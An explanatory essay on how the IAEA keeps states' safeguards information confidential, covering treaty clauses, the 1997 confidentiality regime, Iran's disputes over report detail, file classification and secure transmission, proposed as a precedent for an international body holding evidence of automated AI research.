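# IAEA safeguards confidentiality, and whether it is a model for holding evidence of automated AI research

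## What does the IAEA learn about a state's nuclear work, and why does secrecy matter?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes civilian nuclear energy. It also independently checks whether states are keeping their legal commitments not to divert civilian nuclear material to nuclear explosives. The technical measures it uses for these checks are called safeguards. Inspectors weigh and sample uranium and plutonium, read operators' records, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. They need detailed knowledge of places that governments and companies otherwise keep closed, and the IAEA is legally required to keep that knowledge secret.

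The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all its nuclear material under IAEA checks. The template for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. A state may add a second agreement, the additional protocol, modelled on INFCIRC/540. According to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), a state with such a protocol must give the IAEA more information and access to more locations across its nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from uranium mining to waste storage.

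In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states. It carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International's summary of the Agency's annual statement. Of the 190 states, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and 137 of those also had an additional protocol. The five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept checks only at selected facilities, while India, Israel and Pakistan accept them on particular items.

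Fewer governments have much to report than these totals suggest. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) records that 99 states had a small quantities protocol in mid-2025, which suspends most of the detailed procedures for countries with little or no nuclear material. The sensitive files concern the minority of states with reactors, fuel factories or enrichment plants.

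### The Agency's organs and the Security Council

The Secretariat is the Agency's staff, including its inspectors. Rafael Grossi has led it as Director General since December 2019. CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* lists about 2,500 staff and 181 member states. All the member states sit in the General Conference, which meets once a year, passes resolutions and receives a general report on safeguards that mostly covers methods and totals. The Board of Governors, which has 35 member states and meets five times a year, receives the Director General's findings about particular countries and rules on whether they have complied.

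A case reaches the UN Security Council, which is outside the Agency, in stages. Inspectors find an inconsistency, the Secretariat asks the state to explain it, and if the explanation is inadequate, the Director General tells the Board. The Board can call on the state to take urgent action. If the Board finds that the Agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place, it can report the state to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Agency cannot impose the kind of sanctions the Security Council can, so its influence depends heavily on what it can tell others.

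Iran's case has already gone through these stages. The IAEA Director General's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), went to the Board and in parallel to the Security Council. Each stage also increases the number of readers, from a few analysts to dozens of governments.

### What the state hands over

The IAEA's information about a state starts with the state's own records. Under INFCIRC/153, each government must run a national system of accounting for nuclear material, and the IAEA checks that system's findings with its own measurements. The state sends an initial inventory and descriptions of its facilities, then reports any material that arrives, leaves, gets used up or goes missing. The IAEA (2014), explaining how it applies safeguards to a state as a whole, described this accounting and its verification in the field as the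 core of safeguards.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and weapons typically use around 90%. A gas centrifuge plant raises the concentration by feeding uranium hexafluoride gas through long series of fast-spinning cylinders that gradually separate the isotopes. The same kind of machine can enrich uranium for reactors or weapons.

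The design declaration for such a plant gives its location, purpose and capacity. It describes where cylinders of feed arrive, where the centrifuge halls stand, and where the enriched product and the depleted remainder come out. It also covers the scales, the sampling points and the operator's procedure for taking inventory. It need not explain how to manufacture a centrifuge rotor, since INFCIRC/153 limits the Agency to the minimum information it needs for its task.

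The accounting reports then put quantities to the layout. Suppose, with invented figures, that the plant starts the year with 50 tonnes of uranium, receives 300 tonnes and ships 290. The books should show 60 tonnes. If the operator's stocktaking finds 59.9, the remaining 100 kilograms count as "material unaccounted for":

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

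A gap like this may just be measurement error, because nobody can weigh and sample hundreds of tonnes exactly. The Agency has to give the limits of accuracy alongside the figure. Enrichment matters as much as weight. A hundred kilograms of natural uranium contain about 0.7 kilograms of uranium-235, while the same weight at 60% enrichment contains 60 kilograms. The Agency's "significant quantity" for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. In July 2025 the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one such quantity within a month. Reports about an enrichment plant therefore have to be frequent and fairly exact, and together they are nearly a running record of the plant's activity.

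Under an additional protocol, the state describes not only its nuclear material but also the other buildings on the site, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, mines, exports and imports of specified equipment, and its plans for future nuclear development. For the country in the example, this would include any workshop that makes centrifuge parts, even if it has never held uranium.

### What the Agency adds

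To check these declarations, inspectors can measure the radiation from an item without opening it, or take a small sample for laboratory analysis. They also wipe surfaces for dust, because a single particle of uranium can reveal undeclared work. At enrichment plants they can measure the enrichment of uranium hexafluoride samples on site. They rely on cameras and electronic seals between visits, and some equipment sends its data to the Agency remotely. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the Agency's figures for 2025: nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 24,000 verified seals and over 2,800 commercial satellite images.

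The IAEA has its own laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria, but it also relies on a network that includes 26 qualified laboratories in 13 countries and the European Commission. Physical evidence about one country can therefore leave the Secretariat and be analysed in another country.

Specialists in a "state evaluation group" bring together all the information about a country, including trade data and other open sources. They also work out how that state could obtain enough material for a weapon, by diverting declared stocks, misusing a known plant or building a secret one, and how long each route would take. The Agency sorts the routes into those of up to two years, two to five years, and five years or more, and puts more inspection effort into the short ones. The Agency produces this analysis itself, and if it leaked, it could reveal more than many of the declarations that went into it.

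The IAEA's Statute also encourages other governments to pass on whatever they think would help, and some of them pass on intelligence. The Agency's November 2011 report on Iran drew on information from more than ten member states, including procurement details, financial records and the travel of people said to have taken part in weapons-related work. Iran dismissed the allegations as fabrications. When the IAEA receives such information, it must also keep the supplying government's confidence. This raises a problem that accounting reports do not, because the accused state will want to see evidence whose origin the supplier wants to hide.

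The IAEA sought more outside information after its inspectors missed a secret weapons programme that Iraq ran alongside its declared one. Before 1991, inspectors had concentrated on the material that states declared. Between 1991 and 1993, according to the IAEA (2013), the Board asked the Director General to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct, and approved earlier delivery of design information and the voluntary provision of other information. To check that a state has declared everything, inspectors need some knowledge of the whole country as well as the accounts for its declared stock.

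### Three ways disclosure does harm

Commercial loss is the harm that INFCIRC/153 names explicitly. The Agency must take every precaution to protect "commercial and industrial secrets", and inspectors must arrange their visits to protect them. A competitor of an enrichment company, or a customer negotiating a contract with it, could use routine facts such as how much the plant really produces, how often it stops, what it has in stock and what it plans to build. The company bears most of the damage from disclosure, and much of that damage fades as the figures age.

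When weapons-relevant know-how spreads, the harm falls on other countries and hardly fades. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer with a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan. His network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The leak came from industry, not the IAEA, but it shows how long a stolen design can remain useful. Because other countries bear the harm, the consent of the state that made a declaration is not enough to make publication safe. A government might be willing to waive its commercial secrets, but it still should not publish how a centrifuge works.

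Safeguards information could also help an attacker or saboteur, who needs no nuclear expertise and may care little for the technology. Useful details would include where the material is now, which building holds the critical equipment, when people come and go, and what the plant cannot run without. In June 2026 Grossi told the Board about a drone strike on 17 May that damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates and left it in need of diesel backup power (IAEA, 2026). His account does not tie the strike to safeguards information, but the strike shows why an ordinary site plan can be sensitive, since the part that matters to an attacker may be electrical equipment outside the reactor.

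Iran has made this argument. In February 2026, after the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 on its nuclear facilities, it told the Agency that normal safeguards would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations", according to the IAEA (2026). Iran is a party to the dispute, and its statement does not prove that the Agency's files helped anyone choose a target. The Agency had offered to discuss safeguards approaches that took Iran's security concerns into account, provided that both sides' legal rights and duties did not change.

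The fact most useful to an attacker can also be the one other governments most want to know. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American think tank, criticised the June 2026 report on Iran for giving much less detail about the location of the enriched uranium than Grossi had given in interviews. That detail is essential for judging whether Iran could still build a weapon, but anyone planning another strike could also use it to choose a target.

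### The bargain

States disclose more when they trust the body that holds their information, but that body is useful only if it can report what it finds. INFCIRC/153 bars the IAEA from passing on what it learns, except that it may give its Board of Governors specific information to the extent that its work requires.

The IAEA needs states to disclose information before it can draw conclusions about them. In 2024 it drew no conclusion about 15 states because they still had an old version of the small quantities protocol, which suspends both the initial report on nuclear material and the Agency's right to verify.

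It is harder to show how much trust in the Agency's confidentiality affects which safeguards states accept. The additional protocol is voluntary, and in mid-2025, 47 states with safeguards agreements had yet to bring one into force. Fear of leaks may explain some of the reluctance, but so may cost, slow parliamentary approval, or a government's wish to keep its acceptance as leverage in negotiations. This count alone doesn't show how much each reason matters. Still, a state that doubts the Agency will protect its information has an obvious reason to accept only the safeguards it is legally required to.

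The Agency can usually report a conclusion and keep the data to itself. For 2024, it stated that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 75 states, and governments could use that finding without seeing any plant layouts. When something is wrong, the Director General has to show some of the evidence, because a bare verdict of "not satisfied" would persuade few governments, least of all the accused state's friends. In June 2025, Grossi told the Board that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran, which he named, and that the Agency had concluded that these places were part of an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s (IAEA (2025)).

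The states under most suspicion therefore get the least secrecy, and they are also the states whose cooperation the Agency most needs. Western governments have also pressed for openness, asking the Agency in a joint statement to the Board in June 2026 to make its latest Iran reports public (UK Government, 2026).

Some people who work on AI policy want a comparable international body to hold AI developers' records of how much of the developers' own research AI systems now do. Companies would have to trust it with valuable and possibly dangerous details, and it would still have to be able to raise an alarm. The IAEA has faced similar demands for decades, so it is a natural precedent to examine.

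## What rules bind the Agency and its inspectors to secrecy?

The IAEA's secrecy rules have accumulated since 1956. The Agency's founding treaty binds its staff, the safeguards agreements bind the Agency as an institution, and internal rules from 1997 govern how it handles confidential papers. The 1997 rules came when states were about to give the Agency much more information than before and wanted to know what would happen to it.

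### The Statute

Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute forbids the Director General and the staff, including guards, to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" learned through their official duties. Under the same article, staff may not take instructions from anyone outside the Agency, and member states promise not to try to influence them. An inspector must therefore refuse to answer if her own government asks what she saw abroad. This article does not require member states to keep secret what the Agency tells them.

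The ban on disclosure is "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency", which include reporting violations. Under Article XII.C, inspectors must report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must send the report to the Board. Staff therefore can't use confidentiality as a reason to conceal a violation. But the Statute doesn't specify how much of the evidence should go to the Board with the finding.

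One of the Agency's original purposes was to spread knowledge about peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VIII requires it to gather the information that members supply and make it available in an accessible form. Secrecy was therefore an exception from the start, and safeguards needed their own rules.

### The ban on the institution

The Agency wrote those rules in 1965, extended them in 1966 and 1968, and issued them as INFCIRC/66, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces. They are the basis for the item-by-item checks in India, Israel and Pakistan. They bind the Agency only where a safeguards agreement incorporates them.

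Paragraph 13 repeats the duty of staff to keep secrets and adds an early form of the need-to-know rule. An employee may share a secret only with the Director General and with colleagues whom the Director General has authorised to have it because their safeguards work requires it.

Paragraph 14 goes further than the Statute by forbidding the Agency itself to publish what it learns through safeguards or pass it to any state, organisation or person. It has three exceptions. The Agency may give specific information about a state to the Board, and to staff who need it, but only as far as its safeguards duties require. The Board may decide on its own to publish summarised lists of the items under safeguards. It may publish additional information only if all the states directly concerned agree.

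### Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153

Comprehensive safeguards agreements keep most of this and tighten the rules on publication. Their secrecy clause follows paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, and many later disputes depend on its wording. The version in each state's own agreement is the one that legally binds the Agency. In Iran's agreement, the clause is Article 5.

The paragraph first requires the Agency to use "every precaution" in guarding the commercial and industrial secrets it learns, along with anything else confidential. This duty calls for locks, passwords and staff rules as well as silence. It also covers things inspectors happen to notice during an inspection that they did not come to measure.

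The ban on publishing or communicating applies to "any information" that the Agency obtains through carrying out the agreement, whether or not it is secret. If an inspector records that a reactor was shut on a certain day, the Agency may not pass that on, even if people living nearby could see that no steam was rising from the cooling towers. So the Agency doesn't have to argue with a state about which facts are sensitive before it protects them.

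As an exception to the ban, the Agency may give "specific information" about a state, without the state's consent, to the Board of Governors and to Agency staff who need it for their official safeguards duties. "Specific" means that the Board may receive actual figures, places and dates rather than just a summary. The exception doesn't mention the General Conference or any individual government outside the Board.

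The Agency may share information with either group "only to the extent necessary" for it to fulfil its responsibilities under the agreement. This limit is fairly easy to apply to staff, because a supervisor can decide in advance that a technician who services cameras at one plant doesn't need another country's enrichment figures. It is much harder to apply to the Board, whose members have to judge whether a state is complying and may disagree about what they need to see. Paragraph 5 doesn't name anyone to settle such disagreements.

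Finally, paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 lets the Agency publish summarised information on the nuclear material under safeguards if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree, but it provides no way to publish the details. This is stricter than the older INFCIRC/66, under which the Board could publish a summarised list without the states' consent, and more with it. The ban applies only to the Agency, so a state may publish whatever it likes about its own programme.

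Paragraph 8 reduces how much information the Agency has to protect. It limits requests to the minimum and lets a state ask the Agency to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises.

In one situation, the template keeps the Agency from learning the secret at all. A state may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as fuel for a submarine reactor, if its other undertakings allow that. Under paragraph 14, the Agency must agree with the state on how long safeguards will stop and how the state will report the quantities, but that agreement may not involve any "classified knowledge of the military activity".

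### What states feared in 1996

These rules seemed adequate while the Agency mostly checked declared nuclear material. The additional protocol changed that by widening what states would have to declare. The Board set up Committee 24, which negotiated the final text in 1996 and 1997. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reconstructs the talks from the meeting records. It was written for the US Department of Energy, but it also sets out the positions of governments that disagreed with Washington.

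The Secretariat's first two drafts had no article on confidentiality and relied on INFCIRC/153. Mexico asked for one at the Board's meeting in March 1996, and the third draft had a single sentence promising a "stringent regime". In July, Japan objected that this sentence provided no mechanism. Its delegate argued that the amount of confidential information would grow considerably, and that the treaty banning chemical weapons already had an annex on protecting such information.

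The delegates in 1996 were worried about what could go wrong once the files held much more information, not reacting to a known scandal. Spain remarked that the Agency had never had a problem with confidentiality, and Rosenthal and colleagues knew of no violation of paragraph 5 when they wrote in 2010. Iran disagrees. As early as September 2005, it protested that Western media were getting confidential reports about it before the Board met.

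Germany was especially worried about the spread of weapons technology. Its delegate told the committee that one of the most effective non-proliferation measures ever taken was a late-1950s agreement under which the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Germany kept centrifuge technology classified. An inspector who learned too much could unintentionally undo some of that secrecy. Germany also said that site maps were part of a plant's security and should not leave the premises. Australia added that some states in tense regions guard their plants more heavily than most. Both the state and the Agency are better off if inspectors who don't need to know how the guarding works see as little of it as possible.

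Other delegations asked what would happen after a leak:

- Spain wanted the protocol to spell out the Agency's own responsibility if it failed to keep a secret.
- Brazil proposed that the Agency and the injured state use all available means against the person responsible.
- Germany wanted every member state to treat a breach by an Agency employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws.
- South Korea suggested an independent commission of a few states to enforce the rules and check that inspectors obeyed them.

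Brazil also argued that it would be hard to prosecute inspectors who disclosed confidential information after leaving the Agency. Rosenthal and colleagues thought Brazil was using this difficulty to argue for giving the Agency less information. A government that sincerely fears leaks and one that wants weaker inspections will both ask to share less, so the two motives are hard to separate.

The Secretariat accepted that the article needed more detail but did not want to put the procedures into the treaty. Its officials argued that practical protection would need constant improvement, which a treaty text would prevent. The committee agreed to their proposal to put a clear legal duty in the protocol and the working rules in a separate document that the Agency could update.

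### Article 15 and the regime of 1997

Article 15 of the additional protocol requires the Agency to "maintain a stringent regime" against the disclosure of commercial, technological and industrial secrets and other confidential information. The word "technological" is new, and Argentina proposed it. The regime must include general principles for handling information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for actual or alleged breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically.

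In the committee, Britain proposed a cut that would have confined the article to information obtained through the protocol, since it took the protection of that information to be the article's purpose. Germany, Iran, the United States, Turkey and Nigeria insisted on the broader wording, so that a single strict system would cover both the old safeguards information and the new. Germany also insisted that the procedures for breaches not be limited to the terms of staff contracts. An earlier draft had listed these procedures under staff employment, but the final text lists them as a separate item, which allows for action on a leak that doesn't come from an employee.

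Article 15 lists the subjects the regime must cover and leaves the Secretariat and the Board to decide how to respond to a breach. The text omits the South Korean commission and the German proposal on national laws.

The Secretariat had to write the regime while the committee was still at work. On 13 February 1997 it sent the Board GOV/2897, *The Agency's Regime for the Protection of Safeguards Confidential Information*. In March the Board "generally" endorsed the regime but asked for a supplement that took up governments' suggestions. The Board approved the model protocol on 15 May. In November a group of experts, open to all member states and chaired by Steven McIntosh of Australia, reviewed a draft of the supplement. The Secretariat submitted a revised version on 14 November as GOV/2959, and the Board later adopted it.

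In a 1997 statement that the Acronym Institute reproduced, the IAEA acknowledged the "potential sensitivity" of some of the new measures and said it was updating its secrecy rules. The updating continued after the Board had received its two papers, and the Secretariat sent the Board further documents on the regime in 1998, 1999 and 2002.

Outsiders know the contents of GOV/2897 and GOV/2959 only through quotation and paraphrase. Much of this comes from a letter of protest by Kazem Gharib Abadi, then Iran's ambassador to the Agency, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). Iran was in dispute with the Agency and chose passages that suited its case, so his quotations are better evidence of what the papers contain than of what they leave out.

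According to Gharib Abadi's letter, the 1997 papers start from the Agency's old task of spreading nuclear knowledge and recognise that states have a legitimate interest in limiting that spread for reasons of safety or ownership. A state may ask the Agency to classify a document as safeguards-confidential, and the Agency may not declassify it without that state's consent. He also cites the papers for the principle that the Agency, as a legal person, may itself bear responsibility if it breaks its international duties.

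This much secrecy about confidentiality rules is typical of the Agency. McIntosh and Burr reported in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* that even its 1996 transparency policy had stayed secret for 19 years. The Agency may have good reasons to hide how it handles its files, but states and scholars outside the system have to take much of the regime on trust, or learn about it from a government with a grievance.

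### The inspector

A state also has some say over who inspects it. The Statute requires the Agency only to consult a state before designating inspectors, but paragraph 9 of INFCIRC/153 requires the state's consent. The state may object when the Agency proposes an inspector, or at any later time, and the Agency must then propose someone else. The paragraph doesn't require the state to give a reason, so the state can reject anyone it suspects of working for a rival's intelligence service without having to prove it.

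A country can use the same right to obstruct inspections by refusing the inspectors who know its programme best. The check on this is weak. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board, which can consider "appropriate action". But a refusal may never reach that threshold if it leaves the Agency with enough inspectors, even if they are less experienced.

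The inspector's personal duties are in Staff Regulation 1.06, which applies to everyone in the Secretariat and to all official business, not just safeguards. Staff must show "the utmost discretion". They may not share non-public information they know through their position with any person or government, unless their duties require it or the Director General authorises it. They may not use such information for private advantage, and they may not publish anything based on it without the Director General's written approval. These obligations "shall not cease upon separation from the Secretariat".

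The rule has hardly changed in the Agency's history. The wording is identical in the IAEA's first published regulations, from 1959, and its 1975 edition. The Board revised the regulations in 2002, and the French text, the IAEA's *Statut du personnel de l'Agence*, keeps the same duties. New staff must also swear or solemnly declare that they will work loyally, discreetly and conscientiously, and that they will take no instructions from any government.

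The lifelong duty of secrecy in the last sentence of Regulation 1.06 matters more at the IAEA than it would in a national civil service. Under the 2002 regulations, ordinary staff get fixed-term contracts of at most five years, which the Agency may renew. Some come on secondment from another employer. People who have read confidential files therefore regularly return to national laboratories, ministries, companies and think tanks, where that knowledge is useful.

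When staff leave, they also sign an undertaking, which is public only through Gharib Abadi's letter. He says they affirm that they hold no confidential documents or other materials from the Department of Safeguards, and promise never to pass confidential information to any person or government or use it for publication or private gain. Most of this repeats Regulation 1.06. The statement about documents is a useful addition, because it is easier to prove that someone kept a file than that they talked.

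The immunity of international officials complicates how the Agency could punish a former employee. Regulation 1.06 also lets the Director General authorise disclosures that would otherwise break the rule. The Director General also decides what goes into the reports to the Board.

### How much detail does the Board need?

Iran has challenged those reports for years. In October 2021 Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman of its atomic energy organisation, complained that the Agency's reports were too detailed and cited Article VII.F of the Statute, according to Iran's state news agency (IRNA, 2021). That article gives him weak support, because it makes the duty of secrecy subject to the staff's responsibilities to the Agency, which include reporting to the Board.

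Gharib Abadi had made a more careful case earlier that year. He argued that the phrase "to the extent necessary" limits what a report may contain as well as who may read it, and that the Director General exceeded that limit by giving quantities of nuclear material to the gram and details of how Iran was building and running its plants. He also argued that the Agency could not publish such reports without Iran's consent.

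To show what Iran had agreed to, he quoted the technical arrangements attached to its safeguards agreement, another text that outsiders know through his letter. They allow the Agency to publish a list of the facilities that hold nuclear material, and the amounts and types of material in "effective kilograms". For uranium enriched to 1% or more, this unit is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment:

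effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × (enrichment)²

Two hypothetical stocks, 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% and 3,600 kilograms enriched to 20%, both come to 144 effective kilograms, although the first is much closer to weapons grade. A summary in this unit would protect Iran's secrets very well, but without a breakdown by enrichment it would be of little use to the Board, which has to judge how soon Iran could make a bomb.

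Gharib Abadi's argument is strongest on publication. Paragraph 5 allows the Agency to publish only summaries, and only with the state's consent, which appears to rule out releasing a detailed report over the state's objection. His argument is weaker on what the Board itself may see. The words "summarized" and "agree" are in the sentence on publication, while the sentence on the Board allows "specific information" and doesn't mention consent. If states could veto the details, the Board would receive the least information about the states with the most to hide.

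That still leaves unclear how much the Director General should tell the Board. If inspectors find undeclared highly enriched uranium, the Board plainly needs to know the amount and the enrichment, and probably the site, since the state will have to explain the finding. It is much less clear that the Board's 35 member governments need the building number or the room layout. Reasonable people could disagree about how much detail to disclose, and the right amount may change if the state denies everything and the Board asks for proof.

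The negotiators of the additional protocol settled a similar question about inspections. A state can ask for managed access, in which inspectors get the answer they need without seeing protected details, but this must not stop the Agency from doing what is necessary to check for undeclared work. Greece wanted the text to make clear that the Agency decides what is necessary. Rosenthal and colleagues found in the record that the chairman called the words superfluous because this was already generally understood. Article 15 does not settle the question for reports to the Board.

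In practice the Director General first decides how much information the Board needs, because he signs the report. He works under the Board's authority, and the Board can ask him for more. The Board takes most decisions by simple majority, so the state in question can be outvoted even if it has a seat. The people who want the information therefore also have the main say over how much of it they need.

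Under INFCIRC/153, a state that objects can demand consultations with the Agency. It can also ask the Board to consider how to interpret the agreement, and take part in that discussion. If this fails, either side can take the dispute to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decision is binding. The tribunal cannot hear disputes about a Board finding that the Agency is unable to verify that no diversion has taken place, or about action the Board takes on such a finding. Even when the tribunal can hear a dispute, its decision may come too late to protect the secret, because Board members will already have read the report.

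## How are declarations classified, and what can a state keep on its own premises?

The Agency restricts who may read a state's documents in Vienna, and it lets the state keep some of the most sensitive ones on its own premises. This usually protects them better, because they can't be stolen from Vienna, but it also leaves the Agency's analysts with less to work from.

### Markings on paper

A marking on a Board document shows who may receive it. "Restricted Distribution" means only that the document goes to member states and not to the public. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) is marked both "Restricted Distribution" and "For official use only", but its subject is how the Agency plans safeguards for a state as a whole. These markings therefore do not prove that a document contains any one country's secrets.

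The Board can lift the restriction. A report on safeguards in Iran, IAEA (2026), is stamped "Derestricted 4 March 2026" and has a note that the Board derestricted it at its meeting that day. The note does not mention Iran's consent.

Individual documents that a state hands over can have a different label, "safeguards confidential", which the Agency may not remove without that state's consent. That rule protects the document, but it does not stop the Director General from using a figure from it in a report to the Board if the Board needs the figure. The Board may later publish that report, so some of a declaration's contents can be public within weeks even if the declaration itself stays secret for decades.

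Iran wants to close this gap. In a 2021 letter, which the IAEA circulated at Iran's request, Ambassador Gharib Abadi called "restricted distribution" too weak a label for the reports on Iran and asked for all of them to be stamped "confidential". A new stamp would change little if the same people kept receiving the reports, but he also asked the Agency to send them only to Board members.

### Who chooses the level, and who may look

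The state that submits a file is responsible for setting its security level, according to *How the State Declarations Portal Provides A Secure Communication Channel* (Murray, Mock and colleagues, 2021), a paper by four IAEA staff members. This makes sense, because an official in Vienna can't be expected to know which valve on a drawing took a company ten years to develop. But the state has little reason to choose a low level. Gharib Abadi wrote that Iran had frequently asked the Secretariat to treat everything it gathered during verification in Iran as confidential. If every document has the same label, staff can't use it to identify the few that would do the most damage if leaked.

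Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 bars the Agency from publishing what it learns, however the information is classified. The classification level matters more within the Agency, where it should determine which staff may open a file and how they must store it.

Little public information goes beyond this point. The IAEA's 2016 guidance for states mentions "a comprehensive system of classification and access controls", but for details it refers readers to a November 2010 briefing on GovAtom, a website restricted to member states. The guidance does not list the classification levels or which staff may open files at each. Outsiders know that need-to-know is the rule, but they can't check whether an analyst who covers one country could search another's file, or whether anyone reviews the record of who opened what. In the 2021 letter, Iran, a member state, asked for a briefing on the Agency's methods and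 a visit by an Iranian delegation. It may have found too little detail in the available papers, or wanted to put its complaint on record.

Murray and colleagues don't describe how the Agency protects its internal computers and networks because those systems are sensitive. That is a fair reason, since a description would help an intruder, but the omission also keeps outside experts from pointing out weaknesses. They mention a modernisation project, completed in 2018, that was meant to bring all safeguards information into a single secure environment. One system is easier to guard and search than a dozen old ones, but it is also a more valuable target. How much a dishonest employee could take from it depends on internal partitions that the Agency does not describe.

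### Sending a declaration to Vienna

How states send files to Vienna is much better documented. The first declaration under an additional protocol came by post in March 1998. States have also used fax, microfilm, cassettes, several kinds of disk, USB sticks and email. Email was quick but had security risks, and the record of correspondence between the two sides could be lost when an official left and their inbox was closed.

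In May 2017 the Agency launched the State Declarations Portal, a website for exchanging files with the Department of Safeguards. Take an official who wants to send the yearly accounts of an enrichment plant:

1. She encrypts the file on her own computer with the IAEA's public key, a code that anyone may use to lock a file but that only the IAEA's matching private key can undo.
2. She signs it with a private key of her own, so that the Agency can tell who sent it and whether anyone has altered it.
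3. She logs in with a PIN and a one-time code from a small device that makes a new code every sixty seconds.
4. She uploads the file. The portal rejects files that she has forgotten to encrypt.
5. The file passes through the public-facing portal and the Agency's general network, still locked, to the separate safeguards network. Only there does the Agency decrypt it and check the signature.

The Agency replies in the same way, and can lock a reply so that only one named official in the country can read it. Plant operators can also have accounts, which are kept separate from one another.

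The Agency encrypts every file rather than sorting files by sensitivity, so an official who misjudges a file's sensitivity does not expose it in transit. An intruder who broke into the public-facing server would find encrypted files, but might still learn something from the information attached to each one, including the state, sender, date and description. Encryption also doesn't protect a file once an authorised person on the safeguards network has opened it.

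By mid-2021, 94 states were using the portal and had made 3,551 submissions in a little over four years. In 2020 alone, the Agency registered 23,682 official communications from its members. The two counts may not use the same unit, but states were evidently still sending most of their communications by other routes. Murray and colleagues call the portal the most secure channel available between states and the Department, which implies that many of the other communications were sent less securely.

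### The minimum, and the sealed file

The Agency can also avoid some of this risk by asking for less information, as paragraph 8 of INFCIRC/153 requires. It may request only the minimum information about a facility that it needs to safeguard the nuclear material there.

Paragraph 46 makes this limit more specific by listing what design information is for. The Agency uses the information to identify the features of a plant that matter for safeguards, divide the plant into accounting areas, and choose the points where it will measure material. It also uses the information to plan stocktaking, set the requirements for records, decide how to verify quantities, and place cameras and seals. A government can check a request against this list. The position of every pipe through which enriched gas can leave a centrifuge hall is plainly relevant, because an unmeasured exit would make the accounts inaccurate.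 Knowing what alloy the rotor is made of would serve none of the listed purposes.

If a sensitive step sits in the middle of a plant's flow of material, the state can ask for a special accounting area around it. Inspectors then measure what enters and leaves the area without examining the step itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 kilograms of uranium go in, 497 come out, and the operator declares 3 kilograms of scrap. The accounts balance, and the inspector has learned nothing about the process. If only 490 kilograms came out and the declared scrap were still 3, she would know that 7 were missing, but she would need to learn more about the step to find out whether they were stuck in a filter or had been removed through an undeclared exit.

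If the Agency needs a design document that is too sensitive to send, the state can ask it to examine the document on the state's premises. The state need not hand over a copy as long as the document remains "available for ready further examination". According to the IAEA, the information normally stays at the facility under an IAEA seal. On a later visit, the inspector checks that the seal is intact before opening the file, to confirm that the document is the same one as before. The Agency needs later access because it has to re-examine design information when a plant's operation changes or when better safeguards techniques appear.

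Keeping the drawing on the state's premises protects it from theft in Vienna, but an analyst at headquarters can't compare it with a new satellite image; somebody has to travel. More seriously, the evidence is held by the government it might one day incriminate. A seal shows that someone has opened the cupboard, but it can't stop a government from burning the contents or refusing the inspector a visa. The arrangement suits a cooperating state that is worried about theft, but it is much weaker against a state that has decided to stop cooperating.

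### How an American company asks to withhold a drawing

The United States has written these choices into public regulations, so a reader can follow one document through the system. Its Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear plants and passes their safeguards information to the IAEA. A hypothetical company has a centrifuge plant under IAEA safeguards and a drawing that it has always kept confidential.

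Under the NRC's *§ 75.13 Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a drawing that a company submits goes to the IAEA unless the company makes a case against sending it. The company must object when it submits the drawing, identify the document or the part it is worried about, and give its full reasons. A request to keep the drawing from the public does not count as an objection to sharing it with the IAEA unless the company cites this section specifically.

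The NRC then weighs the company's competitive position against the US commitment to cooperate with the IAEA. It must also consider the IAEA's obligation to protect commercial secrets. This tends to count against the company, since the more the NRC trusts the IAEA's protection, the less reason there is to withhold anything. If the NRC agrees with the company, no copy of the drawing goes to Vienna, but the NRC chooses a place where the drawing will stay readily available to inspectors.

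The same section also lets the NRC decide, where the safeguards agreements allow it, that certain information will be neither sent nor shown to the IAEA. This power covers descriptions of plants and activities but not accounting reports. The United States is a nuclear-weapon state and accepts safeguards voluntarily, with an exclusion for activities of direct national security significance. A non-nuclear-weapon state has no comparable general right under INFCIRC/153 and must let inspectors read the documents, even if it keeps them on its own premises.

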